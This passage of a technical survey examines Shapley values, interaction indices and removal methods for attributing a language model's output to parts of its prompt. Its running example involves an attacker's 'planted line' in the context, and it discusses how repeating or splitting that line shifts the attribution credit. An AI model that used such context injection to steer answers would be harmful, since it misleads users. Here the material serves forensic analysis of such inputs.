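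Even a change of scale can reverse a ranking. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises this issue for logistic regression, whose output one can express as log-odds, as a probability or as a yes-or-no decision. For text, take three segments X, Y and Z, and suppose the probability of the target output is:

| Segments present | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.01 | −4.61 |
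| Y | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| X and Z | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Y and Z | 0.60 | −0.51 |

With three segments, X's Shapley value minus Y's is half of v({X}) − v({Y}) plus half of v({X, Z}) − v({Y, Z}). X is ahead by 0.135 if v is measured in probabilities, but Y is ahead by about 0.49 if v is measured in log-probabilities, because going from 0.01 to 0.04 then counts as a fourfold increase. The axioms give no reason to prefer either scale.

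### When an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticized exact Shapley values as well as SHAP's approximations of them. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. They found classifiers for which some irrelevant inputs had non-zero Shapley values, some relevant inputs had values of zero, and some irrelevant inputs ranked above relevant ones.

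A later paper, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, contains an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the first row. The first input guarantees the output by itself, so it is relevant and the second is not. If absent inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with only the first known, 1.25 with only the second known, and 1 with both known. The first input adds 0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes second, which averages to 0. The second input adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which averages to 0.25, so the irrelevant input gets all the credit.

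The 2023 results assume inputs that are 0 or 1, with all combinations equally likely, and a v that averages the classifier's output over the unknown inputs. Under these assumptions, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values for explainability are fundamentally flawed and suggests that some sets of inputs should not count.

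A year later, the same critics, Létoffé and colleagues, argued that all these failures come from the choice of v, not the Shapley value. They proposed replacements for v based on whether a set of inputs guarantees the prediction. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses one modelled on measures of voting power, which give weight to voters who can swing a decision. If v is 1 when the known inputs guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, the first input in the table gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0.

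For text, whether misjudged relevance is possible depends on v. It is impossible if v is 1 when the target output appears and 0 when it doesn't, and adding a segment never makes the output disappear. A segment in a minimal sufficient set raises v from 0 to 1 when added to the rest of that set, and it never lowers v, so its score is positive. Any other segment never changes v, so its score is 0. The idealised Tuesday example meets both conditions.

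Suppose the probability that a model outputs "Tuesday" is 0.1 with no segments, 0.9 with segment Y alone, and 0.6 whenever segment X is present, with or without Y. Because X alone fixes the probability at 0.6, Y is irrelevant by Huang and Marques-Silva's definition. Adding X raises the probability by 0.5 when Y is absent and lowers it by 0.3 when Y is present, so X's Shapley value is the average, 0.1. Adding Y raises the probability by 0.8 when X is absent and has no effect when X is present, so Y's Shapley value is 0.4. The Shapley value can therefore rank an irrelevant segment above a relevant one even when the analyst deletes segments and doesn't average over missing values. Y's 0.4 is less clearly a mistake, though, because Y has a large effect when X is absent, and the Shapley value counts that case while the logical definition doesn't.

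### Predicting the effect of a change

People often use Shapley values to predict the effect of changing an input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A developer who deletes every segment with a score near zero makes the same inference.

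Their main theorem concerns methods with two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline average. Linearity, in their sense, means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

1. Inputs vary continuously around the case under study, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
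2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, a test that uses only the score and has to work for every model in the class can do no better than random guessing at telling apart any two ways the model might behave near the case, such as its output rising or falling as income rises. The proof builds two models that behave differently near the case, then adjusts their behavior far from it so that both get the same score.

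An attribution method that isn't guaranteed to work for every model might still work on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attribution methods to infer whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Tests based on SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

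The theorem requires a neighbourhood of nearby values, so it doesn't cover segments, which have only two values, present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs, but only if those inputs take more than a few values. The experiments also used small changes to numbers and pixels, so they don't measure how well Shapley values predict the effect of deleting a paragraph.

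The construction behind the proof has a counterpart in text. The planted line in the Tuesday example and the dinner sentence in the context with two copies of B and no planted line both score 2/3, with 1/6 for each of the other segments. But deleting the planted line changes nothing, while deleting the dinner sentence removes the answer. Very high scores are more informative. If v stays between 0 and 1, no contribution can exceed 1, and the leave-one-out comparison has weight 1/n. A Shapley value above 1 − 1/n therefore means that deleting the segment lowers v. With three segments the threshold is 2/3, so neither score above exceeds it. With a hundred it is 0.99, so the rule will rarely help.

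Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model directly. For continuous inputs, they estimate that it can take about 20,000 evaluations to detect, with 90% sensitivity, whether a fairly smooth model reacts to a 5% change in ten features. Testing the effect of deleting one segment from a prompt takes two evaluations.

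## What do single scores hide when segments act together?

When either of two segments is enough to produce the output, the one added first gets all the credit. Each is added first in one of the two orders, so both have a Shapley value of 1/2. When the output requires both segments, the one added second gets all the credit, and both again have a Shapley value of 1/2.

To stop the output, someone has to delete both segments in the first case but only one in the second. Any other rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry would also give the same scores in both cases, because in each case the segments are interchangeable and the total is 1.

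Leave-one-out does separate these two cases, but it can fail with four segments. Suppose the Tuesday context has no planted line but contains, besides the dinner clues B and C, a second pair of clues that leads to the same answer:

- **D** says that the meeting is two days before the audit.
- **E** says that the audit is on Thursday.

All four segments have a leave-one-out score of 0, a single-text score of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/4. These scores would be the same if B worked with E and C worked with D. But in that case, deleting B and C would stop the model from answering Tuesday, whereas in the actual context D and E still lead to that answer. An analyst has to score sets of segments to find out which ones work together.

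### What a set adds beyond its parts

The most direct score for a set is its Harsanyi dividend, also known as its Möbius coefficient. It is named after the economist John Harsanyi, who studied bargaining in groups in the 1950s. The dividend of a set T is the part of v(T) that no smaller set inside T explains:

m(T) = v(T) − the sum of m(S) over every smaller set S inside T

The calculation starts with the empty set, whose dividend is v(∅), and works upwards. Written out in full, it adds and subtracts values of v:

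m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S), summed over every S contained in T

For a pair, the dividend is the interaction defined earlier. In the original Tuesday example, with the planted line A and the two honest segments B and C, the dividends are:

| Set | v | Already explained by smaller sets | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 (from A) | 0 |
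| A, C | 1 | 1 (from A) | 0 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 (from A and from the pair B, C) | −1 |

The three non-zero dividends are the terms that made up the Tuesday function in the argument for the Shapley value's uniqueness. Adding up the dividends of every subset of S gives v(S), so the full list of dividends loses no information. The Shapley value hides which segments work together because it splits each dividend equally among the members of its set and then adds up each segment's shares.

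Dividends become unwieldy when a context contains many copies of the same text. If any one of ten copies is enough to produce the output, each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of copies has a dividend of 1 or −1. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) therefore uses two kinds of term. An AND term takes effect when every member of a set is present. An OR term takes effect when at least one member is present, so a single OR term can represent all ten copies.

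### Positive and negative pairs

A dividend for a pair compares the two segments in an otherwise empty context. The Shapley interaction index averages the same comparison over different sets S of the other segments:

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

As with the Shapley value, all set sizes get equal total weight. In the Tuesday example only one other segment remains, so the index is the average of two numbers:

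| Pair | Without the third segment | With the third segment | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| A, B | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| A, C | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |

An investigator can read the positive index as a sign that B and C belong to the same route, so removing either one breaks it. The negative indices show that A is an alternative to a route involving B and to a route involving C. The investigator would therefore try removing A and either B or C, which is the correct answer here. They couldn't work this out from the Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

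A positive interaction means that segments are complementary only when they raise the probability of the target output. When they lower it, a positive interaction means redundancy and a negative one means complementarity. For example, if two old emails both put the meeting on Wednesday, each alone might lower the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.9 to 0.6, with no further fall when both are present. Their interaction is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.9 = +0.3, although the emails are redundant.

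The scale of v can also create an interaction. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability to its alternative's. Suppose two segments each add 3 to the log-odds, whatever else is present, so they don't interact on that scale. If the starting probability is 0.002, one segment raises it to 0.047 and both raise it to 0.5, which is an interaction of +0.41 in probability. If the starting probability is 0.5, one segment raises it to 0.953 and both raise it to 0.998, so the interaction is −0.41. A negative index may therefore not mean that two segments are redundant if the probability was already close to 1.

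### Two ways to handle larger groups

If an analyst reports only single segments and pairs, the effects of larger groups have to go somewhere. The Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap put them in different places. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give formulas for both in terms of dividends. With pairs as the largest sets, the Tuesday scores are:

| Method | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | Sum |
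|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and pairwise index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 7/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley–Taylor leaves the dividends of single segments unchanged and divides the three-way dividend of −1 equally among the three pairs, so A's score of 1 is still the effect of adding A to an empty context. Faith-Shap instead fits scores to segments and pairs so that the sum of the scores in S predicts v(S) as closely as possible. The fit weights some set sizes more heavily than others and must be exact for the empty and full contexts.

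Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both produce scores that add up to the total effect, while the Shapley values and the pairwise index together do not. Faith-Shap better predicts the effects of the six sets of one or two segments. Its predictions are each off by 1/6, whereas Shapley–Taylor gets the three single segments right but is off by 1/3 for each pair, which makes its total squared error twice as large. However, Faith-Shap gives A a score of 7/6, which is more than the whole context contributes, so the score makes no sense as a share of credit. Shapley–Taylor is better suited to finding what each segment does alone, and Faith-Shap to predicting the effects of removals.

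### Finding a few interactions among many

A hundred segments form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. Standard methods for interaction indices estimate a score for every possible set up to some size, so they soon become impractical. Kang and colleagues note that an existing benchmark for such methods stops at 20 features.

SPEX avoids the list by assuming that only a few interactions are large and that most of those involve few segments. It looks for them with a Fourier transform, which rewrites v as a sum of one coefficient per set. To compute the coefficient of a set T, sort all possible contexts by whether they contain an even or an odd number of T's members. The coefficient is half the difference between the average v in the even group and the average v in the odd group. For the two-segment cases, this gives:

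| How the segments work | Coefficient of each segment | Coefficient of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Each adds half | −1/4 | 0 |
| The output requires both | −1/4 | +1/4 |

The three cases differ only in the pair's coefficient. In Kang and colleagues' conversion formula, the Shapley value uses only the coefficients of sets with an odd number of members, so it is the same in all three cases.

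Computing a coefficient from its definition takes 2ⁿ evaluations. SPEX gets around this in three steps.

1. **Mix the coefficients together.** SPEX links each segment to a random selection of eight imaginary switches and includes the segment when an odd number of its switches are on. The switches have 256 settings, and SPEX runs the model on each one. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, each of which mixes many of the original coefficients. Most coefficients are close to zero, so many sums contain only one large one.
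2. **Identify the large coefficient in each sum.** SPEX repeats the 256 runs after flipping a chosen group of segments, so that those present become absent and the reverse. A coefficient changes sign only if the group contains an odd number of its members. For the pair B and C, flipping B alone reverses the sign, and flipping both leaves it unchanged. SPEX takes its groups from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications. The pattern of sign changes then identifies the set, even if small coefficients in the same sum have corrupted some of the signs.
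3. **Subtract and repeat.** Once SPEX has found a coefficient, it subtracts it from the other sums that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient on its own. SPEX uses three independent sets of switches to give each coefficient several chances to stand out.

SPEX needs many model calls even for shorter inputs, though the number grows slowly with input length. At the main setting, it needs 31,488 calls for 93–215 segments and 43,008 for about 1,000–2,000. A lighter version with four switches needs 1,968 and 2,688 calls for the same ranges. SPEX can fail if the model's behaviour is not sparse.

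Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, the small classifier DistilBERT judged 160 film reviews. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 100 questions each from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, which requires operations such as counting and adding over a paragraph. They measured how well each explanation predicted v for 10,000 random removals per input, using R², the share of the variation in v that the explanation predicts. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

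| Task and segments | Segments per input | Best linear fit | All pairs (Faith-Banzhaf) | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | 64–127 | 0.66 | too many | 0.87 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | too many | 0.71 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| | 256–511 | 0.44 | too many | 0.48 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | too many | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
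| | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | too many | 0.63 |

A linear fit gives every segment a fixed effect and ignores interactions. SPEX beat it in every group, by 0.04 to 0.49. The largest gain came on the shortest HotpotQA inputs, where SPEX isn't necessary. These inputs have at most 13 segments and therefore at most 8,192 subsets, so an analyst could evaluate every subset with fewer calls than the 16,000 or more that SPEX makes. On inputs of 32–63 sentences, listing every pair worked slightly better than SPEX. SPEX is more useful on longer inputs, where its gains are smaller but listing every pair and triple soon becomes impractical.

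Estimated Shapley values often had a negative R² in these tests, as low as −17 for the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the total effect rather than to predict v for random subsets.

They also compared the interactions with human labels. For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the human labels don't show how the pieces combine. The match is therefore good evidence that SPEX finds relevant text, but weaker evidence that it correctly identifies how the pieces combine. The paper also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

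### A wrong answer that depended on four words

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They gave the model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model had to say whether "You should not pull the lever" was true or false, and it wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time.

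Shapley scores attributed the mistake mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

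This test is useful because it changes the model's behaviour instead of only predicting it. It shows that the two words with the worst Shapley scores weren't enough to explain the failure. Showing that all four words matter jointly would also require replacing only "pulling" and "lever". The test also used a single prompt, a puzzle that the model probably recognised from training.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did almost as badly on the same puzzle, with 11.8% correct, but its strongest interactions were different. One linked the words "you haven't yet" in the last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the warning is a reason not to pull the lever. So two models can make the same mistake on the same prompt because of different combinations of words.

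### Using decision trees to reduce the cost

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of model calls by assuming that large interactions usually contain smaller ones that are also large. For example, if B, C and D together have a large coefficient, the pairs among them probably do too. They tested this assumption on samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one member at a time from the sets with the largest coefficients, the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients in more than 80% of cases on average. Neither task involved a model generating an answer from a long prompt, so this is only indirect evidence that the assumption holds for such prompts.

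ProxySPEX first runs the language model on random subsets of the segments. As its surrogate model, it then fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. A tree might check whether B is present and, only if it is, whether C is too, which lets it represent the pair. Finally, ProxySPEX computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. On the two tasks where Butler and colleagues examined this, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. They also use ProxySPEX's output to approximate Shapley values.

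The tests covered film reviews and DROP passages of 256–512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64–128 sentences, and captioned images with 60–85 parts. ProxySPEX used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n model calls. For the HotpotQA inputs, that is about 770–1,800 calls with a multiplier of 2 and 3,100–7,200 with a multiplier of 8. It predicted the model's outputs roughly 15–25% better than a linear fit, and matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. The paper's main text lists an 8B Llama model as the one that answered the questions, but its appendix lists a 3B model.

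The assumption about smaller interactions is less restrictive than it sounds. If the output requires both B and C, neither has an effect alone, so their individual dividends are 0. But B does have an effect when C is present, which is the case in a random half of the contexts. B's average effect is therefore not zero, and a tree can find B first and then C.

Some interactions occur without smaller effects among the same segments. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". In an idealised version, the sentence is positive with both "never" and "fails" or with neither, and negative with only one of them. Each word's average effect is zero, so splitting on either word first doesn't improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees did poorly in simulations with ten five-way interactions and no smaller ones.

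Large combinations are also hard to find because random samples rarely contain them. If an output requires ten segments together, a random half of the context contains all ten only once in 1,024 tries. With 100 segments and the largest budget, about 5,300 calls, ProxySPEX would test the complete combination about five times.

### Searching for the set directly

An investigator who wants to find a few pieces of text that jointly produced an output may not need to measure every interaction. They can instead search for the set whose removal has the greatest effect. *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this by searching for the k tokens that, when masked together, most reduce the probability of the original response.

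*XPrompt* (2024), the first version of the paper, uses the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient" to illustrate what single scores can hide. Removing either "doctor" or "patient" changes little because the model can infer the missing word from the other, so leave-one-out may rank "his" highest.

The search starts by computing a gradient for each token and masking the k tokens with the largest gradients. It then repeatedly picks one masked and one unmasked token, with probabilities that depend on the gradients, and swaps them. The search keeps a swap if it makes the original response less likely. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, while SPEX and ProxySPEX need only outputs.

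Chang and colleagues tested the search on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, with about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. For Llama, the table shows the probability of the original response after masking three tokens, divided by its probability with the full prompt, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Random tokens | Leave-one-out (Captum) | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
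| News summaries | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Mental health counselling | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The joint search did better in all three, but by a large margin only on the news summaries. On Vicuna, all three gaps were small. Chang and colleagues suggest that redundancy between tokens matters much only when a model is good at filling in missing words, though two models are too few to establish this.

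The search reportedly took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 20–30 minutes for leave-one-out. That comparison probably exaggerates the search's advantage, because leave-one-out requires one scoring pass per token, which shouldn't take 20 minutes for prompts of this size. Chang and colleagues attribute the time to Captum repeatedly generating new output.

The search returns a set but does not show how its members are related. In the Tuesday example with k = 2, it could return A with either B or C, but neither result shows that B and C work together or that A is an alternative to them. With k = 1, no choice has any effect, so the analyst has to choose a large enough k.

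Butler and colleagues use integer programming on ProxySPEX's fitted coefficients to find the set of segments, of a given size, whose removal should change the output most. They then test the removal on the real model. Removing these sets changed the output over 20% more than removing sets chosen by a linear fit.

### How common are strong interactions?

For a fixed v, any variation that the best possible linear fit leaves unexplained must come from interactions. On that basis, the SPEX results imply that interactions account for about 16–41% of the variation in the film reviews, 47–62% in HotpotQA and 52–71% in DROP. These figures are approximate because Kang and colleagues estimated the linear fits from samples.

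HotpotQA and DROP probably overstate how much interactions matter in ordinary prompts, since their creators wrote questions that require combining information. Single words also depend on their neighbours more than whole documents do. At the other extreme, *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) found that adding up the effects of details irrelevant to the question explained a median of about 75% of the variation in models' log-odds on new prompts.

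Retrieved documents are likely to fall between these extremes. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* notes that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap, so treating them as independent is unrealistic. Yuan and colleagues found a similar overlap in long documents, where facts were repeated.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that only a small subset of the possible interactions has a substantial effect, and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* reports extracting 50–150 per prompt. These findings support SPEX's assumption that few interactions matter, but they don't justify ignoring interactions, because those few may determine the answer.

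A high R² for a linear fit doesn't rule out strong interactions either. When either of two segments is enough to produce the output, or when the output requires both, the best linear fit still has an R² of 0.67 if all subsets count equally. In the Tuesday example, R² is 0.73. The fit gives A a weight of 0.75, so it predicts that deleting A from the full context will lower v by 0.75, but v doesn't change. Linear fits with a median of 75% explained can therefore still be wrong about the deletions an investigator cares about.

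The random removals behind these numbers usually take out about half of the context. An explanation can predict the model's output well under those removals but poorly when only one or two segments are deleted from the full context, or the reverse. A linear explanation is good enough for ranking segments that contribute mostly separately, but testing the deletions themselves is safer when deciding what to delete.

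An analyst can find many of these problems with a small test on the ten segments with the highest scores. The test measures v for the full context, for each single deletion and for each of the 45 double deletions, which takes 56 evaluations, compared with thousands for ProxySPEX. The analyst then computes v(N) − v(N∖{i}) − v(N∖{j}) + v(N∖{i, j}) for each pair. In the Tuesday example, the result is −1 for A with B and for A with C, which shows that A has an alternative. The result is 0 for B with C because A is still present, so, as with leave-one-out, the analyst has to delete A and test them again.

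The test also fails when three copies of a planted line are each enough to produce the output. Deleting any two leaves the third in place, so every result is 0. The analyst would have to group the copies first or delete larger sets.

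## What counts as a segment, as removing it, and as the output?

Before computing scores, an analyst has to decide how to divide the prompt into segments, what to put in place of a removed segment, and how to turn the output into a number. Each decision can change which text ranks as most influential.

### Where one segment ends

In the Tuesday example, B (the meeting is the day after the board dinner) and C (the dinner is on Monday) could easily be two sentences of one email. If the analyst scores whole emails, B and C become a single segment that is enough for the answer by itself, just like the planted line A. The analyst could also cut the planted line into two halves that work only together. The Shapley values are then:

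| Segments | Planted line (A) | Honest evidence (B and C) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2/3 | 1/6 each, 1/3 together |
| A, and B with C as one email | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two halves of A, and B with C as one email | 1/6 each, 1/3 together | 2/3 |

The full prompt and the model's answer are the same in every row, but the planted line goes from first place to a tie to last place. When evidence comes in parts that must all be present, it takes effect only once the last part is added, which is later on average than a single segment would be added. The competing evidence is then more often added before that last part, so it gets the credit more often.

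Leave-one-out (LOO) scores are 0 in all three rows, but segment boundaries can change them too. In Yuan and colleagues' polling report, deleting one chart leaves the same number in the text beside it, while deleting the whole page removes both.

Segment boundaries can change the scores substantially in real models. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asks language models to choose between two flights and divides the credit for the answer among the pieces of the question. He then computes the share of the summed absolute scores that goes to the two prices and two travel times. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share over sixteen versions of the question was 19.1% when each of 49 words, values and line breaks was a segment. It rose to 40.8% when the segments were ten longer phrases, because a phrase such as "costs $200" also includes the credit for "costs". It reached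 64.7% when he kept the four values separate and pooled everything else, partly because positive and negative contributions cancel inside a pool.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, can score sentences while accounting for the documents they belong to. It averages marginal contributions only over orders in which the members of each group are consecutive. If B and C form a group, this rules out the orders B, A, C and C, A, B. Of the four orders that remain, A comes first in two, and B and C each complete the evidence in one. A therefore gets 1/2, and B and C get 1/4 each.

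The scores of a group's members always add up to the Shapley value the group would have as a single segment. For groups of two, *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) writes each member's score as the average of what it adds when it joins before its partner and when it joins after. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) notes that the Owen value equals the ordinary Shapley value if all segments form one group or each forms its own.

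Grouping also reduces the number of subsets to evaluate. Ten documents with ten sentences each have more than 10³⁰ subsets of sentences, but the Owen value requires only about 5.2 million, because it never splits more than one document at a time. That is still too many for most purposes, so analysts would have to sample here too. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses Owen values for this reason, though it scores parts of a model's response rather than its prompt.

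An analyst can also group copies of the same text. If an attacker repeats the planted line ten times, the copies together receive 98% of the ordinary Shapley credit. Putting all the copies in one group holds their total at 2/3 however many there are and leaves B and C with 1/6 each, but someone has to recognise the copies first.

MExGen, the system in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), chooses segments in stages. It first scores large units such as sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again. If the question is where Beyoncé was born, for example, it can keep the sentence about her profession whole and split the next one into pieces such as "Born" and "in Houston". In a document of 100 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word by LOO takes 2,001 evaluations, while scoring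 the sentences first and then the words of the top three takes 161.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, an existing Shapley-based tool, on eight model-dataset pairs. They measured how much the output changed as they removed the top-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens. MExGen did better on seven of the eight pairs, even when it used LOO for scoring. LOO was only slightly worse than MExGen's two more elaborate scoring methods.

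But scoring in stages can fail when documents are redundant. If one email contains the planted line and another contains B and C, both have a leave-one-out score of 0 in the first stage, which gives no reason to score the parts of either email.

### Four ways to remove text

| Removal | What the model reads | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The remaining text, closed up | Later text moves, and references to the missing segment break |
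| Placeholder | An underscore, blank tokens or a mask symbol | The model may react to the placeholder |
| Replacement | Other text, often sampled from a language model | The new text makes claims of its own |
| Attention masking | The full text, but with the segment hidden from later tokens | The analyst needs access to the model's internals |

A language model uses attention to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) removes a token by blocking every other position from attending to it, which leaves the rest of the text where it was. The block has to cover the rest of the prompt as well as the response, because otherwise a later sentence in the prompt can pick up information from the hidden token and pass it to the response.

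Deleting a segment shifts the position of all the text after it, and this shift may itself change the model's output. Deletion can also change what a remaining word appears to refer to. Suppose the Tuesday prompt contained "The board dinner is in the main hall. It is on Monday." If the analyst deletes the first sentence, "It" may seem to refer to the meeting, and the model may answer "Monday". The sentence about the hall then gets a high score, although it contains no date. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (2026), which scores the segments of generated search queries and summaries, avoids such fragments by testing only runs of consecutive segments. As a result, it never tests two distant segments without the text between them.

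Replacing a segment with other text keeps the prompt fluent but changes what the score measures. If the analyst replaces "Monday" in C with "Thursday", a model that relies on B and C will answer "Friday". The score then measures the effect of one claim relative to another, rather than relative to no claim. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared removing personal details from prompts with replacing them with invented ones. When the task depended on facts, inventing a value did significantly more damage than omitting it, because the model reasoned from a false premise. Replacement did better when users wanted empathy or help with structure.

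Replacing a segment with more natural text doesn't necessarily give better scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried words chosen by the language model BERT and found no measurable benefit over an empty string.

### Do unnatural inputs invalidate the scores?

The oldest objection to removal is that it produces inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word of an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. When they cut a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on down to the word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People who read the original questions scored 81 out of 100, while those who read the shortened ones scored 32.

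Deleting words also changed the scores of the remaining words. When Feng and colleagues deleted a single unimportant word from a question about which company won free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important. They attributed this to the models' overconfidence on nonsense rather than to LOO. But a Shapley value averages over many such shortened inputs, so it includes the model's confident answers to nonsense.

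Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, made this objection more precise. They accept that when removing text lowers a model's confidence, the removal caused the drop. But they object that the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights, while people expect a score to reflect what the model has learned. For example, if a classifier trained on single words has never seen the mask symbol, every word's score compares the model's output on that word with the same untrained response to the symbol.

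Hase and colleagues tested five removal methods on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same random words with each method and measured the remaining accuracy. Accuracy was highest with attention masking and the mask symbol. It was up to 4.7 percentage points lower with deletion, and often more than 10 points below the best method when averaging over sampled replacements. Hase and colleagues interpret lower accuracy as a sign that the input is less natural, but sampled words can also mislead a classifier because they fit another label.

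Their remedy was to include shortened inputs in training, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and nearly eliminated the differences between methods. This remedy doesn't work for explaining what a deployed model did, because retraining produces a different model. The ranking of methods may not carry over either, because BERT and RoBERTa learn the mask symbol in training and most chat models have no such symbol.

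The objection is much weaker for whole documents. If a search had returned four passages instead of five, the program would have built the same prompt that the analyst gets by deleting the fifth, so LOO compares two ordinary prompts. Problems remain if the instructions mention "the five passages below", or if deleting a tool result leaves an agent's request without a reply. Shapley values also require prompts with most or all of the documents missing, and an instruction to answer from the documents makes little sense when there are none.

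A poor placeholder can undo this advantage. *OmniTrace* (2026) hid random passages from a model by replacing the internal representation of each token in them with the average one. This reduced the log-probability of the response by 1.70 per token, whichever passage it hid, so each response token was on average less than a fifth as likely. With blank tokens, the drop was only 0.03. A LOO score computed with the average representation would mostly measure the damage from the replacement.

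### Characters that carry no meaning

Even a layout edit that looks harmless can change the output. The current version of Mohammadi's paper, which first appeared in 2024, tests four recent models with public weights: Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer and two sizes of Gemma 4. In the question he uses most, flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B costs $350 and takes two. The model has to answer with a single letter.

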